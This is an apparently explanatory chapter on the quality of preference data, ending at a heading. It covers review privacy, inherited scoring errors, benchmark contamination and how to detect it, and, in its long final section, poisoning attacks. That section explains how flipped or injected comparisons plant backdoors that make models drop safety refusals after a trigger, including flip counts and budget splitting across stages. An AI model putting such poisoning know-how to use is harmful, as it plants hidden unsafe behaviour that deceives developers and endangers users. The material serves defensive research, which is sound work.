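Users may not realize that when they submit prompts or feedback, a stranger can end up reading what they wrote. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents about hundreds of contractors who work on real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

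This arrangement improves the provenance of the label because OpenAI can instruct the contractors and check their work. But the contractors have to guess what the user wanted. To help them guess, they sometimes see a summary of the information ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can include where the user lives.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts. If 50,000 conversations each contained one personal detail, even a 2 per cent miss rate would expose 1,000 of those details to contractors. The filter can also remove too much, so the lineage should record what it changed. Otherwise, a contractor might mark down an answer for mentioning a detail that the filter had deleted from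 the prompt.

OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says that users can opt out of having their conversations used for training. Leaving a setting on is weak evidence of consent if people don't know what it allows. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT not to share the content, and a person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

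Arena is more open about sharing conversations. LMArena's *FAQ*, written before the site shortened its name to Arena, warns that the site may post conversations publicly without linking them to the user. Someone who typed their own name and employer into the prompt could still be identified. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), it also gives conversations to companies that test unreleased models, after software has removed personal data.

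### Using the feedback more safely

Limiting how many votes from each account enter the training data makes an attack more expensive. With a limit of five, an attacker who wants 200 votes counted needs 40 accounts. The limit also stops a few enthusiasts from outweighing everyone else. Huang and colleagues point out that a rich attacker could still hire many real people, and that users may behave differently once they have to log in.

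Waiting a few weeks before training gives the developer time to find linked accounts and remove their votes. The developer can also ask users a second question, such as whether the advice worked. Their answers would address the short-term approval that OpenAI blamed in its first account, though only some users will reply.

Random audits are good at finding common problems but are likely to miss a small attack. If 200 of ten million votes are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2 per cent chance of containing one. The developer should therefore also look at groups of similar prompts. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because the coin-flip attack worked just as well when Hillel and colleagues varied the wording.

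A bigger change is to use clicks only to find problems and have paid labelers supply the reward. The developer collects conversations that users rated thumbs-down, looks for what went wrong, and has the labelers compare new answers to those prompts. An attacker can then influence which prompts get attention, but not which answer the labelers prefer. Each comparison costs a dollar or more, so this is practical for thousands of conversations but not for every click.

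Paid labelers' ratings can also show where users' clicks are misleading. Suppose users approve of 90 per cent of answers that agree with them and 70 per cent of answers that correct them, while labelers who see the same conversations rate 75 per cent of each kind as good. The users are probably rewarding agreement, and the developer should leave their clicks out of the reward for such prompts. But the labelers may have missed something the users knew, so experts should review some of the cases before the developer decides whom to believe.

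These checks require people to read private conversations. Restricting the checks to users who have clearly agreed protects privacy better, but those users may ask about different things than the users who refused.

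## Finding inherited errors and overlap with test sets

Many developers train on public preference datasets that other people have copied, filtered and merged. An error in one dataset can therefore reach models whose developers never looked at the original. Public datasets may also contain prompts from benchmarks that developers later use for testing, which can make a model look better than it is.

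### How one dataset ends up in many

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes Preference 700K, which merges eight public sources, including HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The paper's own collection, Skywork 80K, takes about 82,000 pairs from seven other datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* then used a revised Skywork 80K as the seed for its 40 million pairs, which came from more than 40 public sources. It also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

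Copies often get new names. In the Hugging Face question *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo mentions three versions of UltraFeedback from three organizations: "ultrafeedback_binarized", "ultrafeedback_binarized_cleaned" and "ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences-cleaned". "Binarized" means somebody reduced the scores to a chosen and a rejected answer, but a user can't tell from "cleaned" which faults are gone. Correcting the original doesn't correct the copies, so a developer needs the lineage of the exact copy in use. Pairs planted by an attacker would spread through copies in the same way.

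### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers from many models. It gave each answer an overall score with a written critique, and separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In the preference data for the small model Zephyr-7B-beta, the overall score determined which answer was preferred.

In late 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the pairs by the chosen answer's score and read the highest-scoring ones. Some of these answers had very negative critiques but the maximum overall score of 10. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 records.

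While working on a fix, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the four separate ratings. It then trained Notus, a model that differed from Zephyr only in its preference data.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (share of wins) | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.2 | 52.9 |

The differences are small. They don't measure the damage from the scoring error, because averaging the ratings changed the chosen answer in about half of the dataset's some 61,000 pairs, while 2,000 faulty records could affect only about 3 per cent of them.

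*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two scoring rules on a version of the data that Argilla had cleaned. The starting model averaged 56.8 across six categories of tests. Training on the overall scores raised the average to 60.3, and training on the averaged ratings raised it to 61.0. Averaging the ratings therefore probably helped a little by itself, but how much the original error hurt performance remains unknown.

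Argilla found the error because the score and the critique contradicted each other. A developer can search for such contradictions automatically, for example by listing every answer with a top overall score but low separate ratings.

If a dataset has only one label per pair, researchers can use a reward model to check the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this for five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model's preferences matched only 70 to 80 per cent of the labels. The other 20 to 30 per cent are not necessarily wrong, because the two answers may be almost equally good and the reward model makes mistakes too. It had probably also been trained on some of the same data, which would make it more likely to repeat an inherited error. The mismatches are most useful as a list of pairs for people to check.

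### Test questions in the same dataset

A second, unrelated fault in UltraFeedback was that some of its prompts came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Ivison, Wang and colleagues discovered this while building the Tülu 2 models, and *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) leaves out the TruthfulQA results of every model trained on UltraFeedback. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, pointed out in his Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* that Zephyr had the same problem.

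Argilla didn't know that UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA when it trained Notus, so the model inherited that fault, though it avoided the dataset's other one. Without TruthfulQA, Notus's lead over Zephyr on the academic tests grows from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

Finding all the affected models was difficult. Lambert (natolambert) reported the overlap to a public leaderboard in the discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. A maintainer asked for a list of the models to flag, ideally with a source for each, and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

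The overlap may not have raised scores much. In a 2024 study, Ivison and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and its TruthfulQA score still rose from 56.6 to 69.3. Training on those prompts alone lowered the score slightly, to 55.7, but this is weaker evidence because TruthfulQA's 817 questions provide little to train on. Nobody could have known the overlap's effect without retraining, so leaving out the scores was a sensible precaution.

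### Why overlap matters twice

A reward model trained on pairs from its own benchmark can score well by memorizing them, and the developer may then choose it over a better one. If the language model is later rewarded for its answers to test prompts, its score overstates how well it would answer new ones. Developers also use benchmarks to choose which checkpoint to keep, so *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that contamination can lead to a worse final model as well as an inflated score.

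Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs and a reward model would get 80 per cent of them right without having seen any. If 5 per cent of the pairs were in its training data, it can remember 50. It would have got 40 of those right anyway, so perfect memory adds 10 correct answers and lifts the score to 81 per cent. If the 50 pairs are hard ones, of which it would otherwise get only 20 right, the score rises to 83 per cent. In general:

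increase in score = share of test seen × (accuracy on seen items − accuracy on them if unseen)

Even one point can change a ranking. In 2024, Skywork's best reward model led RewardBench by 1.1 points.

The 5 per cent has to be a share of the test, not of the training data. If someone copies the entire 1,000-pair benchmark into a dataset of 100,000 pairs, only 1 per cent of the training data is contaminated, but the model has been trained on the whole test.

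*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much overlap with test sets can raise scores. It trained one model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The second model scored 10.8 points higher on average. This is close to a worst case, since ordinary preference data seldom contains three copies of complete benchmarks.

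### Skywork and RewardBench

Skywork's first collection contained prompts from RewardBench, the test on which its reward models ranked first and seventh. Lambert, who helped create RewardBench, published the evidence in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His program looked for sequences of 7 to 13 words that appeared in both a training prompt and a test prompt. It flagged 5,402 training prompts, which matched 673 of the benchmark's nearly 3,000 prompts. One match was a long request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

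Nearly 80 per cent of the matching test prompts were about mathematics or programming. RewardBench includes the same coding problems in six programming languages, so one shared problem can produce six matches.

Most of the flagged training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset of AI-written conversations. Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the user prompts and the answers, starting each time from an empty conversation. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the flagged prompts and that the model reproduced them. RewardBench also took some of its prompts from sources that used popular training sets. The overlap could therefore have arisen without anyone copying the benchmark.

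Skywork removed the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra and released a revised collection. Liu and colleagues ran the same program on two other popular datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, revised | 445 | 460 |

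The revision removed 92 per cent of the matching training prompts, but about two-thirds of the affected test prompts still had a match. Liu and colleagues think the remaining matches are probably harmless. Some may be stock phrases, since seven shared words count as a match.

Retraining on the revised data raised the smaller reward model's score from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every match gave almost the same results. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. This is plausible because the program compared only prompts, and the same prompt can come with different answers. The gains are small enough to be partly chance, but there is no sign that the overlap had inflated the scores.

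### How to search for overlap

Exact matching takes the least effort and can find many overlaps, usually after differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing are removed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from the safety benchmark BeaverTails overlapped with the study's training data, and 185 of these were exact matches. The study then reported results only on the prompts without overlap.

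Searching for shared word sequences, called n-grams, also finds partial copies. Short sequences produce many false alarms, while long ones miss more copies. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) developers required a match of eight tokens instead of the usual five, gave rare sequences more weight and required closer matches for short questions. They scanned their data for overlap with 208 benchmarks but removed it only for the 18 whose results they reported. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 would have to check for overlap again.

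Checking writing prompts for overlap takes extra care because many share phrases such as "write a story about". *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a filter that also requires a shared detail, such as a name or a quoted title, before removing a prompt. It removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) reports using six-word sequences to find possible overlaps, comparing the full texts with another program and then checking the flagged examples by hand.

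Embeddings can help find texts that express similar meanings in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. The table shows what each method would probably do if the test contained the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Prompt in the training data | Exact matching | Seven-word sequences | Embeddings |
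|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the capital of france" | Finds it | Miss it, because it has only six words | Find it |
| "Which city is the French capital?" | Misses it | Miss it | Usually find it |
| "Quelle est la capitale de la France ?" | Misses it | Miss it | Find it if the embedding model handles French |
| The original question inside a long prompt | Misses it | Miss it | May miss it |
| "What is the capital of Finland?" | Correctly ignores it | Correctly ignore it | May flag it by mistake |

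The biggest weakness of word matching is that it misses paraphrases and translations, and K2-Horizon acknowledges that its search would find neither. Word matching can also miss a multiple-choice question if someone has shuffled the options or changed "A)" to "a.".

For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA searched for possible overlaps with test sets using both shared words and embeddings, then had an AI judge classify each one as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or method, or just similar in style. The judge flagged about 3 per cent of these candidates, not of all the training data, as severe contamination. It did not check overlaps that both searches had missed.

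None of these searches finds test questions that the base model saw before preference training. They also can't detect that a developer tried different data mixtures and kept the one with the best benchmark score. Liu and colleagues reached 96.8 on RewardBench after further filtering, but held back that model, partly because they couldn't tell whether it had improved or had only become better at the test.

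### Splitting by prompt

A developer who sets aside part of a preference dataset for testing can accidentally create overlap between the test and training sets. Suppose each prompt has four answers, which make six pairs. If the developer randomly puts 10 per cent of all pairs in the test set, all but about 1 in 100,000 test pairs will share a prompt with a pair in the training set. A reward model that has learned that A beats B and B beats C can then predict that A beats C without learning anything that applies to new prompts.

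To avoid this, the developer should group all pairs with the same or nearly the same prompt, then assign whole groups to training or testing. Arabov (2026), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives similar advice for duplicate or related documents. The groups should include paraphrases and translations of the prompt, and finding these requires the same searches as finding benchmark overlap.

### Testing for shallow cues

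Even when the training and test sets share no prompts, a reward model can do well on the test by using a cue that has little to do with quality. To check for this, a developer can measure how often a simple rule, such as "choose the longer answer", predicts the label. A slightly better check is to train a small model on features such as length, headings, bullet points and opening words, then test it on new prompts.

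Suppose the longer answer wins 620 of 1,000 test pairs, so always picking the longer answer is 62 per cent accurate. A reward model that is 70 per cent accurate does better overall but could still do worse than guessing on the pairs where the shorter answer wins. It could be right on 527 of the 620 pairs where the longer answer wins and on only 173 of the other 380. The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for the two groups.

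A cue that predicts labels can reflect a real preference, such as wanting more detail. It is more worrying if it comes from how the dataset was built. In the safety data that Skywork used, for example, the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is always a refusal, so on those prompts a model could predict the label from the words "I can't help" alone. The dataset also includes harmless prompts for which refusal is the wrong choice, so a model has to use the prompt as well.

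In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025), lead author of HelpSteer3-Preference, tested whether reward models rely on a formatting cue. Prompts in one part of JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, tell the model to repeat its final answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. The correct choice stayed the same, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about as well as before.

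| Skywork reward model | Drop in points | Original accuracy | Without repeated letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, built on Llama | 5.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| Revised first version, built on Llama | 5.8 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| V2, built on Qwen | 5.9 | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| V2, built on Llama | 4.6 | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, built on Llama, with 40 million pairs | 13.6 | 80.5% | 66.9% |

The model trained on the most data lost its lead. This suggests it relied on the benchmark's format, perhaps because its training data, which Skywork hasn't released, contained similar examples. But the test has only 154 questions, so the 13.6-point drop amounts to 21 answers. Wang doesn't consider it proof of contamination. Such tests are still useful because outsiders can run them without the training data.

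## Working out what poisoned comparisons can do

Most of the faults described so far are accidental, but a person who poisons preference data wants a particular result, such as a chatbot that praises one company or that drops its safety rules when a prompt contains a secret phrase. What the attacker can achieve depends on which parts of the data they can change and how the developer trains on the data.

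### What an attacker can change

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the simplest threat model for preference data, a dishonest labeler receives a prompt and two answers and controls only the label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calls this arguably the most realistic scenario.

At least one contractor says they have poisoned comparisons. They told Cox in September 2026 that they sometimes chose the worst answers to sabotage the models' training, and at other times ignored the answers and chose at random. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

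That doubt is probably justified for the general quality of the data. If 300 labelers share the work equally and one of them always picks the worse answer, about 0.3 per cent of the labels are wrong. In a team of 40, however, the same person would produce 2.5 per cent of the labels, and some attacks have worked in experiments with a smaller share than that.

A labeler who also writes the prompts can do more than one who only judges answers, because they can put a trigger in the prompt and then reward the wrong answer to it. Rando and Tramèr studied this case in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which the same person wrote each prompt and judged the answers.

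A vendor or dataset publisher can inject complete preference pairs and so control what the answers say. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added such pairs to public datasets. In *POISONBENCH* (2025), Fu, Sharma and colleagues rewrote a few per cent of the existing pairs. A publisher can also give developers a reason to use the poisoned data. In all 30 tests that Wu, Hong and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoned data raised a model's benchmark score while planting a backdoor, although the tests used ordinary training examples, not preference pairs.

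Some attackers don't need to control the labels. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) consider a contributor who submits pairs of images for other people to judge. The researchers designed the pairs so that an honest labeler would choose the image the attacker wants. Gold items and agreement rates would not reveal the attack, since the labelers do their job properly. The researchers concede that the attacker's access to the labeling workforce is a premise, "not a verifiable fact".

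Finally, an attacker may reach more than one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the example answers that a model learns to imitate and the preference pairs it trains on afterwards.

### Random and directed error

Suppose a share p of careful labelers prefer answer A, and a share e of all labels then flips at random. A keeps p(1 − e) of the labels and gains (1 − p)e from people who had chosen the other answer. Its new share is

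p(1 − 2e) + e

If p is 80 per cent and e is 20 per cent, A's share falls to 68 per cent. As with the Paris pair, the preference weakens but does not reverse as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

Directed error can reverse a preference with far fewer flips than random error. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 concern one dangerous topic, and the labels favor the safe answer in 800 of those. An attacker who flips 301 of the 800, about 0.3 per cent of the dataset, leaves only 499 of the 1,000 in favor of the safe answer. The same number of flips spread at random over all 100,000 pairs would reduce an 80 per cent preference to about 79.8 per cent.

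Wu, whose *Aligning to Illusions* also includes the experiment with secretly swapped choices, measured how much random label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the labels on up to half of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models on the results. On correctly labeled test pairs, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3 per cent of training labels were wrong for the 86-million-parameter model, and 32.6 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter model.

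The formula gives a figure between the two. An 80 per cent preference means odds of 4 to 1 and a score gap of 1.39. Halving the gap means odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent preference. Flipping a random 22 per cent of the labels would produce this change.

Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, barely reflects this loss. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, because accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. The model also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30 per cent of labels were wrong.

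Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than a random pick, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for the chosen answers still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would think the selection was working.

The effect of labelling errors also depends on how they are distributed. The smaller model reversed about 20 per cent of its verdicts on the test pairs when Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels at random, and 40 per cent when Wu instead concentrated the swaps on one kind of pair.

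Methods that tolerate random noise may not help much against an attacker. Fu and colleagues tested a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. Their directed attack lowered the model's quality scores by 28.6 points on average, compared with 30.0 points for ordinary DPO.

### What one flipped label does in training

In the Paris example, the correct label pushed the score gap one way with a strength of 0.23, and the reversed label pushed it the other way with a strength of 0.77. The two strengths add up to 1, as they would if the model were undecided (0.5 and 0.5) or nearly certain (0.05 and 0.95), so flipping a label changes the push by 1 whatever the model has already learned.

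In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified form of DPO. In their model, a fixed list of numbers describes each answer, and training learns only how much weight to give each number. The gradient is the combined push of all the pairs on those weights. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two answers' lists.

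This leads to a minimum number of flips. Training settles where all the pushes cancel out. At the model the attacker wants, the honest data still pushes the weights away, and the flips have to cancel that push. Each list has a length of at most 1, so two lists differ by at most 2 and one flip contributes at most 2β:

flips needed ≥ strength of the honest push / 2β

If the gradient from the honest data has a norm of 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 20 / 0.2 = 100 flips.

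The number of flips needed can be much higher than this minimum, which is enough only if every flip pushes in exactly the right direction. Sometimes no set of flips will produce the model the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues recovered planted attacks of 7 flips among 50 real pairs and 10 flips among 401, but they had built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed. Their tests don't show how often an attacker with a goal of their own would find one.

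In a full language model, the shift from each flip also depends on the model's state, so the bound of 100 doesn't apply directly. The theory is more useful as a warning against treating the size of a known attack as a safety margin. Kusaka and colleagues show that an attacker can often match the effect of an existing attack using fewer flips, especially when the dataset is large compared with the number of features the reward model uses.

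### Experiments with poisoned pairs

The table lists the main results on preference data. "Stanford" is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which derives its labels from votes on Reddit.

| Study | Model and training | Data | Poisoned share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward models built on Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.5% | With the trigger, accuracy falls from 75% to 44% |
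| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, full RLHF | Same | About 5% | Backdoor survives into the final model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 (11 billion), RLHF | Stanford; HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 1%; 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models up to 32 billion, DPO | HH-RLHF | 3% | Mentions of a chosen name rise by 0.7 to 82 points |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 (1.7 billion), DPO | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 1.5% | Attack works on 92.8% of harmful prompts with the trigger |
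| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 (1.7 billion), RLHF | Same | 5% | Almost none |

Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 poisoned pairs to corrupt a reward model. Its accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell below 50 per cent, meaning it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even when 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

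Getting the backdoor into the final language model took about ten times as many pairs. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can't write or judge the model's answers, so the backdoor spreads only if the model happens to write a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly. The 5 per cent figure also assumes that the developer reuses the labelers' prompts, including those with the trigger, at this stage. Fewer pairs were enough when the models trained on the data for longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic.

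When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of the reward model's pairs and nothing else, the attack almost never worked on the final model. Their result may differ from Rando and Tramèr's because Rando and Tramèr also trained their starting model on the poisoned data, which would have taught it to write harmful answers after the trigger. However, Rando and Tramèr say their attack works without this step. The two studies also used different language models, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

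*Best-of-Venom* supports the idea that the starting model matters. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a model to mention a certain company, organization or group in a positive or negative light. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models scored the planted answer above the one people had originally preferred in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for a clean reward model. On the Stanford data, the figure rose from 65 to 90 per cent. The clean model's 65 per cent suggests that the AI-written planted answers already looked better than many Reddit comments.

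Most of these attacks also affected the language model, especially the positive ones. After three rounds of training, ten of the twelve positive attacks made the model praise the target in at least 95 per cent of answers, which would be hard for users to miss. Five attacks, most of them negative, stayed at 3 per cent or less.

The researchers had put the planted text into the model's example answers as well as the preference pairs. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the language model already mentioned the target in the desired way in more than about 5 per cent of its answers. The coin-flip attack through user votes had the same limitation.

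DPO removes this obstacle for the attacker because it trains the language model directly on the text of the poisoned answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) found DPO more vulnerable than reinforcement learning with a reward model. Sanderson and colleagues cite this finding, and their own results agree with it. Their attack worked on 92.8 per cent of harmful prompts with the trigger when 1.5 per cent of the pairs were poisoned, and on all of them when 2 per cent were.

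### How the effect grows with the dose

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 per cent and counted how often models mentioned a chosen name. They found a log-linear relationship, in which each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by a constant. The constant was about 4.2 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and one company's name.

| Poisoned share | Frequency according to the fit |
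|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

The paper's equation suggests that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the comparisons would make the model mention the company only about 15 per cent more often, which is still less than once in a thousand answers. Most of the danger comes from the last few percentage points of poison. For this name, the equation seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

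The fit is also only a rough guide. Above a poisoned share of 5.2 per cent, it predicts that more than 100 per cent of answers will mention the company, which is impossible. For the larger model Qwen 1.5 (14 billion parameters), it predicts about 6.5 per cent at a poisoned share of 3 per cent, but the paper's main test found about 65 per cent. A developer can't safely use a curve measured on one model to calculate how much poison is tolerable for another.

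The same study also poisoned 5 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs to lower the quality of answers. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by less than 12. Some backdoors also responded to triggers that resembled the planted ones but never appeared in the training data. Finding the exact trigger in a dataset therefore doesn't reveal everything that can set off the behavior.

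### Poisoning more than one stage

Developers usually train a model on example answers before they use preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned some of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, or about 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

Preference training on clean data then suppressed the backdoor but did not remove it. After DPO on clean pairs, the attack almost never worked, and in the smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, this was true even with 4 per cent of the refusals poisoned. The table shows how a small amount of poison in the preference pairs brought the backdoor back in that model.

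| Refusals poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as two ways of using the same 1.5 per cent budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Half a per cent is about 22 of the 4,500 refusals, but about 210 of the preference pairs if the study used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in that part of HH-RLHF. In that case, an attacker with access to both stages would need about 190 fewer poisoned items by splitting the poison, which makes splitting even more advantageous than the paper suggests.

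When training used a reward model and reinforcement learning, poisoning only one stage was not enough. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals and 5 per cent of the reward model's pairs largely succeeded on the larger models, but the paper describes the smallest one as entirely resistant. A developer who tested each dataset separately, with everything else clean, could have judged both harmless.

One attacker who can reach both datasets is more worrying than two who don't know about each other. When Llama 3 was poisoned with a different trigger in each stage, a prompt containing both triggers had about the same effect as one containing only the later stage's trigger. The combined attacks that worked so well used the same trigger in both stages, which would require one attacker or close coordination. A single vendor that supplies both example answers and preference pairs could do this.

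### A fixed share or a fixed number

How much a larger dataset protects against poisoning depends on whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of samples. Suppose 600 poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in a dataset of 40,000. If the attacker needs a fixed share, a dataset of 400,000 would take 6,000 poisoned pairs, and a developer can make an attack harder by collecting more honest data. If the attacker needs a fixed number, 600 pairs are still enough, and the larger dataset mainly makes them harder to find.

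Theoretical results suggest that the poisoned share of a dataset matters more than the number of poisoned pairs. Yang and colleagues summarize a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who injects pairs to mislead training needs a number that grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Yang and colleagues' own bound for flipped pairs supports the same conclusion. In that bound, the attacker has to cancel the combined push of all the honest pairs, which roughly doubles when the dataset is doubled with more pairs of the same kind.

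The best-known evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to continue text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

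They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo on example answers to make them obey harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But the clean data they added was unrelated to harmful requests. They always included as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the poisoned share of the examples about harmful requests was always half. The experiment shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute an attack, but it didn't test whether a large number of additional refusals would.

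Both sides may therefore be right about different attacks. Honest pairs counteract poisoned ones mainly on the behavior they cover. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give worse medical answers to everyone has to outweigh all the honest labels on medical answers, and their number grows with the dataset. Few honest labels directly counteract an attack that uses a rare trigger, because almost no honest pair contains the trigger. This explanation fits the proofs and the experiments, but nobody has tested it properly on preference pairs. Rando and Tramèr, Fu and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all varied the amount of poison in datasets of a fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned pairs rose together.

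Hillel and colleagues came closer to such a test with user votes, and found that 100 poisoned votes still had an effect among 10,000 honest ones. A direct test would hold the number of poisoned pairs at a few hundred while adding honest pairs, first on other subjects and then on the same subject as the poisoned pairs. Until someone runs it, a developer should consider both the number and the percentage of poisoned pairs, and not assume that a low percentage is safe.

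### From small models to commercial ones

The largest model in these preference experiments had 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 10 billion. Fu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability to poisoning. The table shows how much more often Qwen 2.5 models mentioned a chosen name, averaged over four names, after the researchers poisoned 3 per cent of the pairs.

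| Parameters | Increase in mentions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8 points |
| 3 billion | 16 points |
| 7 billion | 31 points |
| 14 billion | 78 points |
| 32 billion | 54 points |

In the Yi 1.5 family, by contrast, the increase was 2.3 points for the 6-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 9-billion-parameter model. Results varied more between families than between most model sizes, so tests on a small open model are a poor guide to how many pairs it would take to poison a particular commercial one.

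Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways that probably make attacks harder. The researchers put poisoned pairs directly into the training data, with no second labeler to outvote them and no vendor to check the work. They used one or two datasets, whereas OpenAI combines several reward signals and NVIDIA mixes preference data with verifiable rewards. Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards has no preference labels to corrupt. But a large company also buys data from many more people and trains in more stages, which could help an attacker. The experiments show that poisoned comparisons can plant hidden behavior, but none covers a whole commercial process, so they don't show how much it would cost to do this to ChatGPT or Claude.

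The researchers in these studies simulated the attacks on their own models. Souly and colleagues write that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the practical feasibility of this is "less well studied". The contractor who spoke to Cox described real sabotage but mentioned no trigger or particular goal, and there is no evidence that their labels changed a model. A more careful attacker would be harder to notice, because the poisoned reward models did as well as clean ones on ordinary test pairs.

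## Protecting training against poisoned comparisons

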